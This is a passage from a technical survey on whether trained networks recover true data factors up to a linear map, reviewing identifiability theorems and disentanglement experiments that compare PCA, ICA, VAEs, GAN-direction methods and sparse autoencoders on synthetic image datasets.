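The labels used to train an ordinary classifier constrain its representation, even without a total-correlation penalty or a restricted decoder. Under certain conditions, training determines everything except an unknown invertible matrix. Separating the factors is then the linear problem $e = Dz$, which ICA can solve if the factors are suitable.

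### Two networks with the same outputs

Most classifiers and language models end in the same way. The network computes a representation $e(x)$ with $n$ entries, and each possible label $c$ has a vector $u_c$ of the same length. In a language model, the labels are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). The softmax function turns the inner products into probabilities:

$$p(c|x) = \frac{\exp(u_c^\top e(x))}{\sum_{c'}\exp(u_{c'}^\top e(x))}.$$

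Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, ask how much two such networks can differ if they give the same probabilities for every input. Let the second network have representation $e'$ and label vectors $u'_c$. Dividing the probability of label $c$ by that of a reference label 0 cancels the sum, and taking logarithms gives

$$(u_c - u_0)^\top e(x) = (u'_c - u'_0)^\top e'(x).$$

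Every label except the reference supplies one such equation. Take $n$ of them and stack the differences as the rows of two matrices, $U$ and $U'$. Then $Ue(x) = U'e'(x)$, and if both matrices are invertible,

$$e'(x) = U'^{-1}U\,e(x).$$

So a single matrix converts one representation into the other for all inputs, however nonlinear the networks are. The matrices must be invertible, a requirement that Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. It requires at least $n+1$ labels whose vectors do not all lie in one hyperplane.

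For example, suppose one network has $e = (z_1, z_2)$ and three labels with vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Another has $e' = (2z_1 + z_2,\; z_1 + 2z_2)$, the mixture that PCA failed to separate earlier, and label vectors (0, 0), (⅔, −⅓) and (−⅓, ⅔). In both networks the inner products are 0, $z_1$ and $z_2$, so the predictions and the loss are identical. Training therefore doesn't favor the separated version. With only the first two labels, the loss would depend on $z_1$ alone, and the rest of the representation could be anything without changing it.

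Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on a simulated problem with 18 classes and two-dimensional representations, and the representations in each pair were almost linearly related. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the relation between self-supervised networks' representations became more linear with longer training, more data and wider layers. They also compared four released sizes of GPT-2 and found that the representations were more strongly correlated in the last layer, the only one the theorem covers, than in three earlier layers. But the four models have different widths and make different predictions, so they meet the theorem's conditions only loosely. Researchers often fit sparse autoencoders to middle layers, which the theorem doesn't cover.

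### From another network to the true factors

Two networks could agree with each other and both represent the factors in the same distorted way. To rule this out, one can assume that the true label probabilities are themselves a softmax of the factors, with $p(c|x)$ proportional to $\exp(v_c^\top z)$ for some vectors $v_c$. The factors then take the place of one of the two networks. A network that learns the probabilities exactly must satisfy $Ue = Vz$, where the rows of $V$ are the differences $v_c - v_0$, and so

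$$e = U^{-1}Vz.$$

This is the linear model with $D = U^{-1}V$. The remaining question is why label probabilities should have this form.

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, derive the required class probabilities by assuming that images cluster by class. The factors of each image form a vector $z$ of length 1, which is a point on a sphere. Each class has a centre $v_c$ on the sphere, and the vectors for that class scatter around it in a von Mises–Fisher distribution, with density proportional to $\exp(\kappa v_c^\top z)$. A larger $\kappa$ means tighter clusters. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives class $c$ a probability, given $z$, proportional to the same expression. The theorem also assumes that different values of $z$ never produce the same image, that the representation has as many dimensions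 as $z$, that the class centres are diverse, and that training reaches the global minimum of cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.

In their simulations with 100 classes, a linear map from the learned representation explained 99.8% of the variance in the factors when there were five, 97.2% when there were ten and 82.1% when there were twenty. Replacing the assumed clusters with normally distributed ones made almost no difference, but Laplace-distributed ones lowered the five-factor result to 85.4%. Very tight clusters ($\kappa = 50$) lowered it to 65.5%, even though they satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

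Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, had used the same idea without human labels. Their method, time-contrastive learning, cuts a recording into segments and trains a network to tell which segment each moment came from. They assume that a smooth, invertible function mixes independent sources, and that the sources' distributions change from segment to segment. In the simplest case, the log-density of source $i$ in segment $\tau$ is $\lambda_i(\tau)\,q(z_i)$ plus a constant. With $q(z) = -|z|$, this is a Laplace source whose spread changes over time. Subtracting the log-densities of two segments cancels the unknown Jacobian, as it did for iVAE, and leaves

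$$\sum_i \big(\lambda_i(\tau) - \lambda_i(1)\big)\,q(z_i) + \text{constant}.$$

The log-ratios are therefore linear in the $q(z_i)$. If the $\lambda_i$ change in sufficiently different ways and the network has as many outputs as there are sources, its representation is an invertible linear mixture of the $q(z_i)$, plus a constant. Linear ICA then separates the $q(z_i)$, which can't be Gaussian because $q$ has an upper limit. The separated values usually give only the size of each source, not its sign. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the signs of such sources can be recovered in principle, but say the procedure may be very hard to implement.

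"Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA" tests time-contrastive learning followed by FastICA on 20 simulated Laplace sources. The combination recovered the sources' absolute values reasonably well after nonlinear mixing, while a linear ICA method, a kernel method and a denoising autoencoder failed. Recovery improved with more segments and worsened with more layers of mixing. Features learned from magnetic recordings of brain activity in nine people at rest were better than the alternatives at predicting which kind of stimulus the same people received in other sessions. That result supports only time-contrastive learning, because replacing ICA with whitening would have given the same accuracy.

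### Contrastive learning and the leftover rotation

Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise which of many images is the partner of a given one, such as a cropped or recoloured copy. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) analyses the common version in which every representation has length 1 and a pair's score is the inner product of its two representations divided by a constant. The analysis assumes that the factors are uniform on a sphere, that a partner's factors follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around the original's, and that each comparison includes a very large number of unrelated images. At the optimum, the inner product of any two representations is proportional to that of the true factors. Only a rotation, possibly with a reflection, preserves all inner products, so the network recovers the factors up to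 an orthogonal matrix and a scale.

ICA can't remove that rotation. Rotating a uniform distribution on a sphere doesn't change it, and its coordinates are dependent because their squares add up to 1. The partners don't help either, because their distribution depends only on an inner product, which rotation also leaves unchanged. The assumptions that make the first step work therefore prevent ICA from working here.

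If the factors are instead uniform in a box, they are independent and non-Gaussian, so ICA should be able to separate them. Zimmermann and colleagues show that a suitable loss can also do this without ICA. Suppose the probability of a partner falls with the sum of the absolute differences between the factors, and the loss uses the same distance. Rotating a change of (1, 0) by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71), which raises the distance from 1 to 1.41. Most rotations therefore no longer fit, which leaves only the order, signs and scale of the factors undetermined.

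They also built 3DIdent, a set of 250,000 rendered images with ten factors, including the position, rotation and colour of an object. In the first three rows of the table, the factors of each image's partner are normally distributed around the image's own. The last row uses ordinary image augmentations. The third column gives how much of the factors' variance a linear map explains. The fourth gives the average correlation between coordinates and factors when each coordinate is matched to one factor.

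| Partner images | Space of the representation | Variance explained | Matched correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar factors | Box | 96.7% | 0.98 |
| Similar factors | Unrestricted | 96.4% | 0.55 |
| Similar factors | Sphere | 65.7% | 0.42 |
| Augmented copies | Sphere | 45.5% | 0.46 |

In the second row, the representation contains nearly all the information about the factors, but its individual coordinates do not follow them, as one would expect if only a linear mixture remained. In the last row, which is closest to common practice, even the best linear map misses more than half the variance. Augmentations probably change some factors a great deal and others hardly at all, which is far from the assumed distribution.

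### Testing PCA and ICA after supervised training

*Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) compares supervised training alone with the same training followed by PCA or ICA. The paper assumes a vector $z$ of $d$ independent, non-Gaussian factors and $k$ regression tasks whose answers are $\Gamma z$ plus noise, for some matrix $\Gamma$. If $e$ is the network's representation and $\Theta$ is its last layer, the best possible predictions satisfy $\Theta e = \Gamma z$. When $k = d$ and both matrices are invertible, $e = \Theta^{-1}\Gamma z$, so the representation is a linear mixture of the factors and ICA recovers them. PCA is not guaranteed to recover them because the columns of $\Theta^{-1}\Gamma$ need not be orthogonal.

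The experiments used 16, 24 or 50 factors, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. A random, invertible two-layer network mixed them into the input. The number of tasks was 50%, 75% or 100% of the number of factors, and each network trained on 5,000 examples. Ahuja and colleagues scored the results by matched correlation, as in the table above.

| Type of task | Factors | Result of adding ICA |
|---|---|---|
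| Regression | 16, 24, 50 | Clearly better than no further step or PCA, even with half as many tasks as factors |
| Classification | 16 | Better, by a smaller margin |
| Classification | 24 | Better with 18 or 24 tasks, but not with 12 |
| Classification | 50 | No improvement |

All three versions predicted the labels about equally well, so accuracy on the training task does not show whether the coordinates are separated. Ahuja and colleagues attribute the weaker results in classification to the networks not having learned the best possible predictor.

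The success with half as many tasks as factors is surprising, because the loss then constrains only $k$ combinations of the factors. Ahuja and colleagues prove a result for a single task, but only for a different procedure that imposes independence during training, and under much stronger assumptions about the factors' distribution and the possible encoders. A simpler explanation is that the mixing was not very nonlinear. Ahuja and colleagues built it the same way as Zimmermann and colleagues, in whose simulations a linear map from the raw inputs already explained about two thirds of the factors' variance. Running ICA on the raw inputs, or on an untrained network's representation, would have shown how much the supervised training contributed. Two-valued factors are also easy for ICA to separate, because they have the lowest possible kurtosis.

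### Sparse coding in place of ICA

Klindt and colleagues extend the argument to superposition. In their account, training first makes the representation linear in the factors. Because there are more factors than dimensions, sparse coding then replaces ICA. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, suggests that this can work when

$$n > C\,K\log(N/K),$$

where $N$ is the number of factors, $K$ is the largest number active at once and $C$ is a constant. For 100,000 factors with 40 active, $K\log(N/K)$ is about 313, and for a million factors it is only about 405. The bound assumes a known dictionary, however, and in practice the dictionary has to be learned as well.

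The last step is to check whether people can interpret the components, assuming that a single factor makes more sense to them than a mixture. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Murphy and colleagues in which people had to spot the word that did not belong in a group. The participants' precision was 46% for groups taken from the dimensions of a singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA, and 92% for groups from a sparse code.

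Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the first two steps are not fully compatible. The theorem for classifiers requires as many dimensions as factors, which excludes superposition. It also assumes that the factors lie on a sphere, where typically every coordinate is nonzero, while sparse coding needs most coordinates to be zero.

Adapting the algebra can remove the first mismatch. Suppose the log-ratios of the label probabilities are linear in all $N$ factors but depend on only $n$ independent combinations of them. Then $Ue = Vz$ still holds, where $V$ is $n \times N$, and $e = U^{-1}Vz$ is a superposition of all the factors. If the log-ratios depend on more than $n$ combinations, no network with an $n$-dimensional last layer can produce the true probabilities, so the proof's starting assumption fails. I know of no good reason to expect exactly $n$ combinations in a real language model,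 so this is at best an approximation.

### Too few labels, and imperfect training

GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 dimensions, so it has enough labels for the diversity condition. Image classifiers can have too few. Reizinger and colleagues tested two networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which is enough for a vision transformer with 768 dimensions but not for a ResNet-50 with 2,048. Linear classifiers could predict most of the human-annotated properties of the images, such as texture, from both networks with above-chance accuracy. They did slightly better on the ResNet-50, even though it has too few classes to meet the condition.

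They also trained networks with 512-dimensional representations to name the shape in dSprites images, which contain only three shapes. Linear predictions of the shape's position from these representations had a correlation of 0.99 with the true position, compared with 0.92 for predictions from the raw pixels. But position has no bearing on the label in this dataset, so a perfect classifier could discard it. The theorem therefore can't explain why position remained readable, and the architecture is a more likely reason. Linear representations seem to be more common than the theory predicts, which helps post-hoc methods but is weak support for the theory's explanation.

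The proofs also assume exact probabilities, and a low loss does not guarantee accurate log-ratios. If a label has a true probability of one in a million and the network assigns it one in ten thousand, the loss rises by less than 0.0001, but the log-ratio is wrong by 4.6. Multiplying by $U^{-1}$ can enlarge such errors when the label vectors are nearly linearly dependent. When the labels are certain, the true log-ratios are infinite and cross-entropy has no minimum. Tight clusters come close to this case, which may be why recovery was poor at $\kappa = 50$.

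### Dependent and circular factors

The derivation of $e = U^{-1}Vz$ does not require independent factors, so it also covers correlated ones, which ICA can't separate. A subtler form of this problem can arise in time-contrastive learning. The sources are independent within each segment, but if their amplitudes all increase at the same times, their absolute values are correlated over the whole recording. The condition on the $\lambda_i$ allows this.

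Some factors, such as an object's orientation or the day of the week, are circular and cannot be represented by a single direction, so Reizinger and colleagues left such factors out of their image tests. A network may still recover the sine and cosine of the angle up to a linear map if the training task's log-ratios are linear in them. But when all angles are equally common, whitening produces a uniform circle, and ICA cannot determine which axes to use. It is then more useful to treat the plane containing the circle as one unit, and computing the angle from it takes a nonlinear function.

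Adding up concepts can also lose information about which ones belong to the same object. Klindt and colleagues point out that the sum of "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" is the same for a blue triangle beside a red square as for a red triangle beside a blue square. A network that distinguishes the two scenes must represent more than that sum, such as a separate direction for each combination of colour and shape.

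## Image experiments in which the true factors are known

When researchers generate the data, they can compare every coordinate of a representation with the true factors that produced each image. They can also hold one factor fixed while the others vary, or deliberately correlate two factors. The usual test set is Shapes3D, which contains 480,000 images. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) lists six factors for Shapes3D: floor colour, wall colour, object colour, object size, object type and angle. Similar sets include dSprites (flat shapes), Cars3D (three factors), MPI3D (a robot arm, seven factors) and Isaac3D (a kitchen, nine factors).

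### Two scores

The mutual information gap (MIG) measures whether a single coordinate stands out as the carrier of each factor. For each factor $z_k$, one computes how much information every coordinate $y_j$ has about it and subtracts the second-highest value from the highest. Dividing by the factor's entropy $H(z_k)$ puts the result between 0 and 1, and the score is the average over all $K$ factors:

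$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(y_{j_k};z_k) - \max_{j\neq j_k} I(y_j;z_k)}{H(z_k)},$$

where $j_k$ is the coordinate with the most information about $z_k$.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which are three separate scores. Most papers report the first, and "DCI" below means that one. It measures whether each coordinate serves a single factor. One trains a model to predict each factor from all the coordinates and records how much the prediction relies on each. If $p_{jk}$ is the share of coordinate $j$'s importance that goes to factor $k$, the coordinate scores

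$$1 + \sum_{k} p_{jk}\log_K p_{jk}.$$

Each coordinate scores 1 if it helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The overall score is the average of these scores, weighted by the importance of each coordinate.

The earlier example with two independent factors, each +1 or −1, shows how MIG works. PCA returned their sum and difference. The sum determines $z_1$ when it is 2 or −2, which is half the time, and gives no information about it when it is 0. The sum therefore has half a bit of information about $z_1$, and so does the difference. The gap is zero for both factors, so MIG is 0. For each factor, one ICA component has one bit of information and the other has none, so MIG is 1. The table adds two other cases. Its DCI values hold if the predictor relies equally on equally useful coordinates.

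| Coordinates | MIG | DCI |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ and $z_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Sum and difference | 0 | 0 |
| $z_1$, a copy of $z_1$, and $z_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| $2z_1 + z_2$, and a constant | 1 | 0 |

MIG penalises copies, while DCI penalises coordinates that mix factors. In the last row, MIG is perfect even though one coordinate contains both factors. The two scores can also differ widely in real networks. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), a standard VAE trained on Shapes3D had a DCI of 0.669 but a MIG of only 0.035, apparently because several coordinates carried the same information. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) reports that allowing more components lowered the completeness score on Shapes3D, although the factors stayed just as predictable.

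Both scores measure how well individual axes match individual factors, not how much information the axes hold together. Axes that encode the sum and difference of two factors score 0, even though together they determine both factors exactly. *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) therefore estimates directions in the latent space first and computes MIG after projecting onto them, which in effect scores the network together with a post-hoc method.

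### Twelve thousand models

In the largest early test of methods applied during training, Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of VAE, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, on seven datasets. They trained each kind at six regularisation strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength. Every model had the same architecture, with ten latents.

The choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Objective and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. A run with a poor setting often scored higher than one with a good setting because of the seed alone. No objective was consistently best, although the range of strengths was fixed in advance and some objective might have done better with other values.

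This would matter less if one could recognise the good runs. Someone with labels can compute the scores, but would have little need for an unsupervised method. Locatello and colleagues tested quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the estimated total correlation, and found no consistent relation to disentanglement. They also tried choosing settings on one labelled dataset and using them on another. The table shows how often a new run with the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model.

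| Setting chosen with | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| A different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Chance is about 50%, so a setting tuned elsewhere helps very little. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same conclusions.

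Stronger regularisation generally made the randomly sampled latents less correlated, as intended, but it generally made the encoder's means, which people normally use as the representation, more correlated. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlation between the means directly. Training with a penalty on dependence can therefore leave correlation that PCA or ICA could remove afterwards, though this result doesn't show whether removing it helps.

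Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable evidence that disentangled representations let a classifier learn from fewer examples. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, since few of their models were well disentangled.

### When two factors are correlated

In all these datasets the factors vary independently, which suits methods that look for independent latents. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) resampled the images so that one pair of factors tended to rise and fall together, and trained 4,260 models. This correlation should make the factors harder to separate. A VAE's prior treats its latents as independent, so if each latent followed one factor, the model would also generate combinations that are rare or missing in the data, and would fit the data less well than an entangled model can.

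When object size and angle were strongly correlated in Shapes3D, one of the model's latents typically followed the direction in which the two rise together, and another followed the direction at right angles to it, as happens when PCA is applied to correlated factors. Träuble and colleagues scored how hard each pair of factors was to separate, with higher scores meaning harder. The correlated pair scored 0.38, compared with a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. Without the correlation, the same pair scored 0.08. The effect was much smaller on dSprites (0.17 against 0.13) and MPI3D (0.20 against 0.16). Scores averaged over all the factors did not reveal the problem, because most pairs were unaffected.

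Träuble and colleagues used a small number of labels to reduce the entanglement of the two latents. They fitted a linear regression from the latents to the two true factors and used its predictions in place of the latents. With 100 labelled images, the entanglement of the pair fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and with 10,000 it fell to 0.15. The regression worked because the network encoded both factors almost linearly, but along directions that didn't match the individual latents. One model trained on strongly correlated factors could also reconstruct combinations of size and angle that it had never seen, and the latent codes of these combinations extended the grid formed by the familiar ones. The linear correction failed when the correlated factors had no natural order or when their information was spread over other latents.

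Supervision during training worked at least as well. β-VAEs trained on pairs of images that differed in a single factor, with no label saying which one, often reached a perfect DCI even when the factors were strongly correlated. So in these experiments, whether a method had some supervision mattered more than whether it was applied during or after training.

### Directions in an image generator

*Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models* (Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a network trained with no disentangling penalty can compete with the VAEs. It uses StyleGAN 2, a GAN in which a small network converts random noise into a "style vector" $w$ and the rest of the generator turns $w$ into an image.

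The procedure has two stages, both after the GAN is trained. The first stage finds ten orthogonal directions in the space of style vectors $w$ and stacks them as the columns of a matrix $N$. A generated image is then represented by $wN$, its ten scores along those directions. Because the style vectors of real images are unknown, the second stage generates 500,000 images, for which $w$ is known, and trains an encoder to predict $wN$ from the image alone.

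They compared four ways of finding the directions:

- GANspace runs PCA on 20,000 style vectors and keeps the directions of greatest variance.
- ClosedForm ignores the style vectors' distribution. It takes the weight matrix $A$ that first processes $w$ and finds the unit directions $n$ that make $\|An\|$ largest, which are the singular vectors of $A$.
- DeepSpectral, which Khrulkov and colleagues introduced, does the same with the Jacobian of a deeper layer at one chosen point.
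- LatentDiscovery learns the directions together with a second network, which sees an image before and after a shift and has to guess which direction was used and how far the shift went.

GANspace is therefore PCA on the generator's inputs, while ClosedForm and DeepSpectral are closer to PCA on how strongly the generator responds. Unlike ICA, none of the four methods is designed to find independent scores.

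On Isaac3D, the post-hoc method ClosedForm reached a MIG of 0.448, compared with 0.404 for the better of two sizes of InfoStyleGAN, which adds an InfoGAN-style reward during training. The difference is only about half of InfoStyleGAN's standard deviation of 0.085. Khrulkov and colleagues trained only one GAN on Isaac3D and varied just the encoder, so ClosedForm's standard deviation of 0.005 doesn't show that it is more stable. On the other datasets they trained eight GANs, and ClosedForm's standard deviation on Shapes3D was 0.073.

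Their comparison with VAEs is even weaker. The earlier VAE studies had published exact numbers only for Cars3D, so Khrulkov and colleagues reconstructed the other score distributions from published plots.

For *Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2021) ran the VAEs and the post-hoc methods themselves, 25 times each. The table gives MIG with its standard deviation.

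| Method | Shapes3D, Khrulkov and colleagues | Shapes3D, Ren and colleagues | MPI3D, Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANspace (PCA) | 0.188 ± 0.070 | 0.121 ± 0.048 | 0.163 ± 0.065 |
| ClosedForm | 0.216 ± 0.073 | 0.307 ± 0.124 | 0.183 ± 0.081 |
| DeepSpectral | 0.398 ± 0.086 | 0.356 ± 0.090 | 0.093 ± 0.035 |
| LatentDiscovery | 0.160 ± 0.061 | 0.168 ± 0.056 | 0.097 ± 0.057 |
| FactorVAE | – | 0.434 ± 0.143 | 0.099 ± 0.029 |
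| β-TCVAE | – | 0.406 ± 0.175 | 0.114 ± 0.042 |
| DisCo | – | 0.512 ± 0.068 | 0.222 ± 0.027 |

On Shapes3D, both VAEs beat all four of the earlier post-hoc methods, but on MPI3D, PCA and ClosedForm beat both VAEs. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on the dataset. PCA in style space, for example, ranks last on Shapes3D and third on MPI3D.

DisCo, Ren and colleagues' own method, leads in both columns. It leaves the generator fixed and learns the directions and the encoder together, by contrasting the changes that different directions cause. It is post-hoc with respect to the generator, but its encoder is trained with a disentangling loss that rewards changes affecting a single coordinate. In one test, removing that loss lowered MIG on Shapes3D from 0.547 to 0.134, while DCI fell only from 0.730 to 0.681. DisCo is also sensitive to its settings, and changing one threshold from 0.95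 to 0.8 more than halved its MIG. Someone without labels would have to guess that threshold, much as users of VAEs have to guess the regularisation strength.

### PCA and ICA on the same networks

Leemann and colleagues kept each network fixed and changed only the axes of its representation, whereas most of the comparisons so far are between different networks. They trained four kinds of VAE on Shapes3D, correlating one of three pairs of factors at a time, which gives twelve settings. The difference between the two correlated factors, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, followed a normal distribution with standard deviation $s = 0.4$. They then applied PCA, ICA and their own two methods, disjoint mechanisms and independent mechanisms, which are based on pixel gradients. They also trained a classifier with a six-dimensional representation to recognise eight classes defined by object colour, wall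 colour, shape and orientation. The table gives DCI for some of the results.

| Network and correlated factors | Original axes | PCA | ICA | Disjoint mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, floor and background colour | 0.497 | 0.263 | 0.574 | 0.641 |
| DIP-VAE, floor and background colour | 0.631 | 0.158 | 0.630 | 0.684 |
| FactorVAE, orientation and size | 0.712 | 0.556 | 0.340 | 0.556 |
| Classifier, no correlation | 0.286 | 0.343 | 0.652 | 0.369 |
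| Classifier, floor and background colour ($s = 0.2$) | 0.247 | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.392 |

PCA lowered the score in all twelve VAE settings. The drop was largest for DIP-VAE, at about 70–75%. The theory suggests this is because DIP-VAE pushes the covariance matrix of its latents towards the identity, so all directions have nearly the same variance and PCA may return practically any rotation. ICA left DIP-VAE's score almost unchanged, presumably because it found much the same axes the network already had.

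ICA raised the score in only two of the twelve settings, both with a β-VAE. This isn't surprising, since the correlated factors violated ICA's main assumption, that factors are independent, and the VAEs had already separated several factors. Disjoint mechanisms scored higher than the original axes in eleven settings. The exception was FactorVAE with correlated orientation and size, where the original axes scored 0.712 and the best post-hoc result, from independent mechanisms, was 0.595. A post-hoc method can therefore make the separation worse, and a user can't tell when this has happened without labels.

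ICA got its best result on the classifier. Training for classification pulls the representation into clusters, which are far from Gaussian, and does nothing to put factors on separate coordinates. With independent factors, ICA raised the score from 0.286 to 0.652. At $s = 0.2$ it scored 0.311, below PCA. Disjoint mechanisms scored highest there, at 0.392, but its lead over PCA was no larger than the standard errors.

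Leemann and colleagues also drew the factors from a Gaussian distribution, which ICA can't handle even in theory. The β-VAE's score began to fall when the correlation between floor and background colour reached about 0.5. Their own methods scored 0.145 higher than the β-VAE on average, up to a correlation of 0.85. Beyond that the advantage disappeared, possibly because the network had merged the two colours.

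The images in Shapes3D satisfy the disjoint-mechanisms assumption only roughly. None of the methods came close to a perfect score, which Leemann and colleagues attribute to factors that the networks encode nonlinearly and that no matrix can separate. Because DCI averages over the whole representation, a gain of a few hundredths can reflect a clear improvement on the one pair of factors that was entangled.

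### Ordinary autoencoders with ICA

Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2023. A newer one tests the case that theory favours most, in which the factors are independent, the network is trained without a disentangling penalty, and ICA is applied afterwards. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method approximately recovers independent, non-Gaussian factors if the autoencoder reconstructs the images perfectly and both the image-generating process and the decoder nearly preserve small distances. Under these conditions, the representation equals the factors up to a rotation and a small error, and ICA finds the rotation.

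To test this, they trained plain autoencoders and varied only the weight decay, a penalty on large weights that keeps the decoder from stretching distances too much. They scored the results on modularity, explicitness and compactness. Modularity, which is much like DCI, is how far each coordinate encodes only one factor. Explicitness is how completely the representation captures the factors, and compactness is how far each factor is confined to one coordinate. The table shows modularity.

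| Method | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

On Shapes3D, explicitness was 0.99 both before and after ICA, so the plain autoencoder's representation already contained nearly all the information about the factors, and ICA only rearranged it. PCA applied directly to the images does far worse. *From Core to Detail* (2026) reports a MIG of 0.02 and a DCI of 0.22 for PCA of noisy Shapes3D pixels. Training seems to do the nonlinear part of separating the factors, even when the objective has no term for separating them.

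However, ICA's advantage depends on the score used. Its average compactness was 0.40, compared with 0.55 for β-VAE and 0.59 for β-TCVAE. MIG rewards compactness, so a comparison by MIG might well have favoured the VAEs. Nelson and colleagues also took the VAE results from an earlier paper and, following that paper's protocol, used labels to select the best models. They did not report results for PCA on the same autoencoders. ICA barely helped on MPI3D, a dataset of photographs of a real robot.

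Training-time methods have meanwhile moved to other kinds of generator. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a sparsity penalty during training and reports that, with a diffusion model on Shapes3D, the floor or wall colour can be swapped between images without changing anything else. On Cars3D, though, the penalty raised DCI only from 0.135 to 0.144. Almost all methods score low on Cars3D, and DisCo scored 0.271.

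### Features from self-supervised and diffusion models

Large pretrained vision models have no list of true factors, so researchers compare components with human labels instead. Nelson and colleagues applied PCA and ICA to OpenPhenom, a network trained on microscope images of cells by filling in hidden parts of each image. They trained classifiers to detect whether a particular gene had been altered and tested them on held-out laboratory plates. For the gene MTOR, the area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.663 with the original coordinates, 0.690 after whitening along the PCA axes, and 0.705 after ICA's further rotation.

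A random rotation of the whitened coordinates, a control that most studies lack, gave 0.679. ICA had the highest accuracy for all six genes, so its choice of axes seems to matter, although the gains over PCA were at most 0.025. The classifier was an ensemble of decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time and therefore benefit much more from good axes than a plain linear classifier would.

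Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) found a larger lead for sparse autoencoders over PCA in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*. They fitted several methods, without using labels, to the features of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision model. They then checked how well the best single component for each class picked out that class, such as people or toilets, in the labelled ADE20K photographs.

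| Method | Mean average precision | Classes with a good match |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.224 | 26.4% |
| PCA | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| K-means | 0.031 | 2.6% |

The SAE had 16,384 components, while PCA had at most 1,024. Having more components makes a good match more likely, but it doesn't fully explain the SAE's success, because k-means also had 16,384 clusters and came last. K-means did have the purest top matches. Among the 16 patches that activated a component most strongly, 79.5% belonged to the same class, compared with 74.8% for the SAE. A Matryoshka SAE that used only 6.5 components per patch on average reconstructed the features much less accurately but still found a good match for 40.5% of the classes, so good reconstruction doesn't explain the SAE's success either. Beattie and colleagues did not test ICA, so it is unclear how much of the gap between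 the SAE and PCA comes from sparsity and how much from PCA's requirement that directions be orthogonal.

Two other recent papers use PCA and SAEs as alternatives. *ELROND* (2026) looks for editing directions in diffusion models by applying either PCA or a TopK SAE to a set of gradients. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) can use different dictionaries. If labels are available, it finds the orthogonal directions whose scores best match them. Otherwise it uses PCA, or an SAE when there may be more concepts than dimensions.

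### What small synthetic worlds leave out

The synthetic datasets have between three and nine factors, and the VAEs usually have ten latents, so superposition is unnecessary. These experiments therefore can't show how well PCA or ICA would work with thousands of concepts in a few hundred dimensions. They are also unlikely to reveal any advantage of sparse dictionaries.

The factors are also few, discrete, uniformly distributed and unconfounded, as Locatello and colleagues note about their own study. Every combination occurs unless an experimenter removes some. Real concepts, by contrast, often contain one another or apply to only some images. Beak length, for example, applies only to images that contain a bird.

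A score can only compare components with the factors on the experimenter's list. If a network represented an object's apparent area, which depends on its size and shape, both MIG and DCI would score that as a mixture, even if area were the more useful quantity. Photographs usually have no agreed list of factors. When Leemann and colleagues analysed a classifier of 200 bird species, they couldn't compute DCI, so they compared components with human annotations. One component from disjoint mechanisms ran from black birds to white ones. It is easy to interpret, but it does not show that the network represents plumage colour as a single factor.

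Results may not carry over even from one synthetic dataset to another. Locatello and colleagues found that good settings transferred reliably only between dSprites and a version of it with coloured shapes. If different settings work for flat shapes and toy cars, a ranking of methods on Shapes3D is weak evidence of how they would rank on photographs, and even weaker evidence of how they would rank on text.

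## Measurements on trained language models

Nobody has a list of the true factors for an ordinary language model, so researchers use substitutes such as labelling and sparse probing. In labelling, a person or another language model reads the text on which a component is most active, describes the pattern, and checks the description against new text. In sparse probing, researchers collect texts that do or don't involve some concept and test how well the two groups can be distinguished using only a handful of components.

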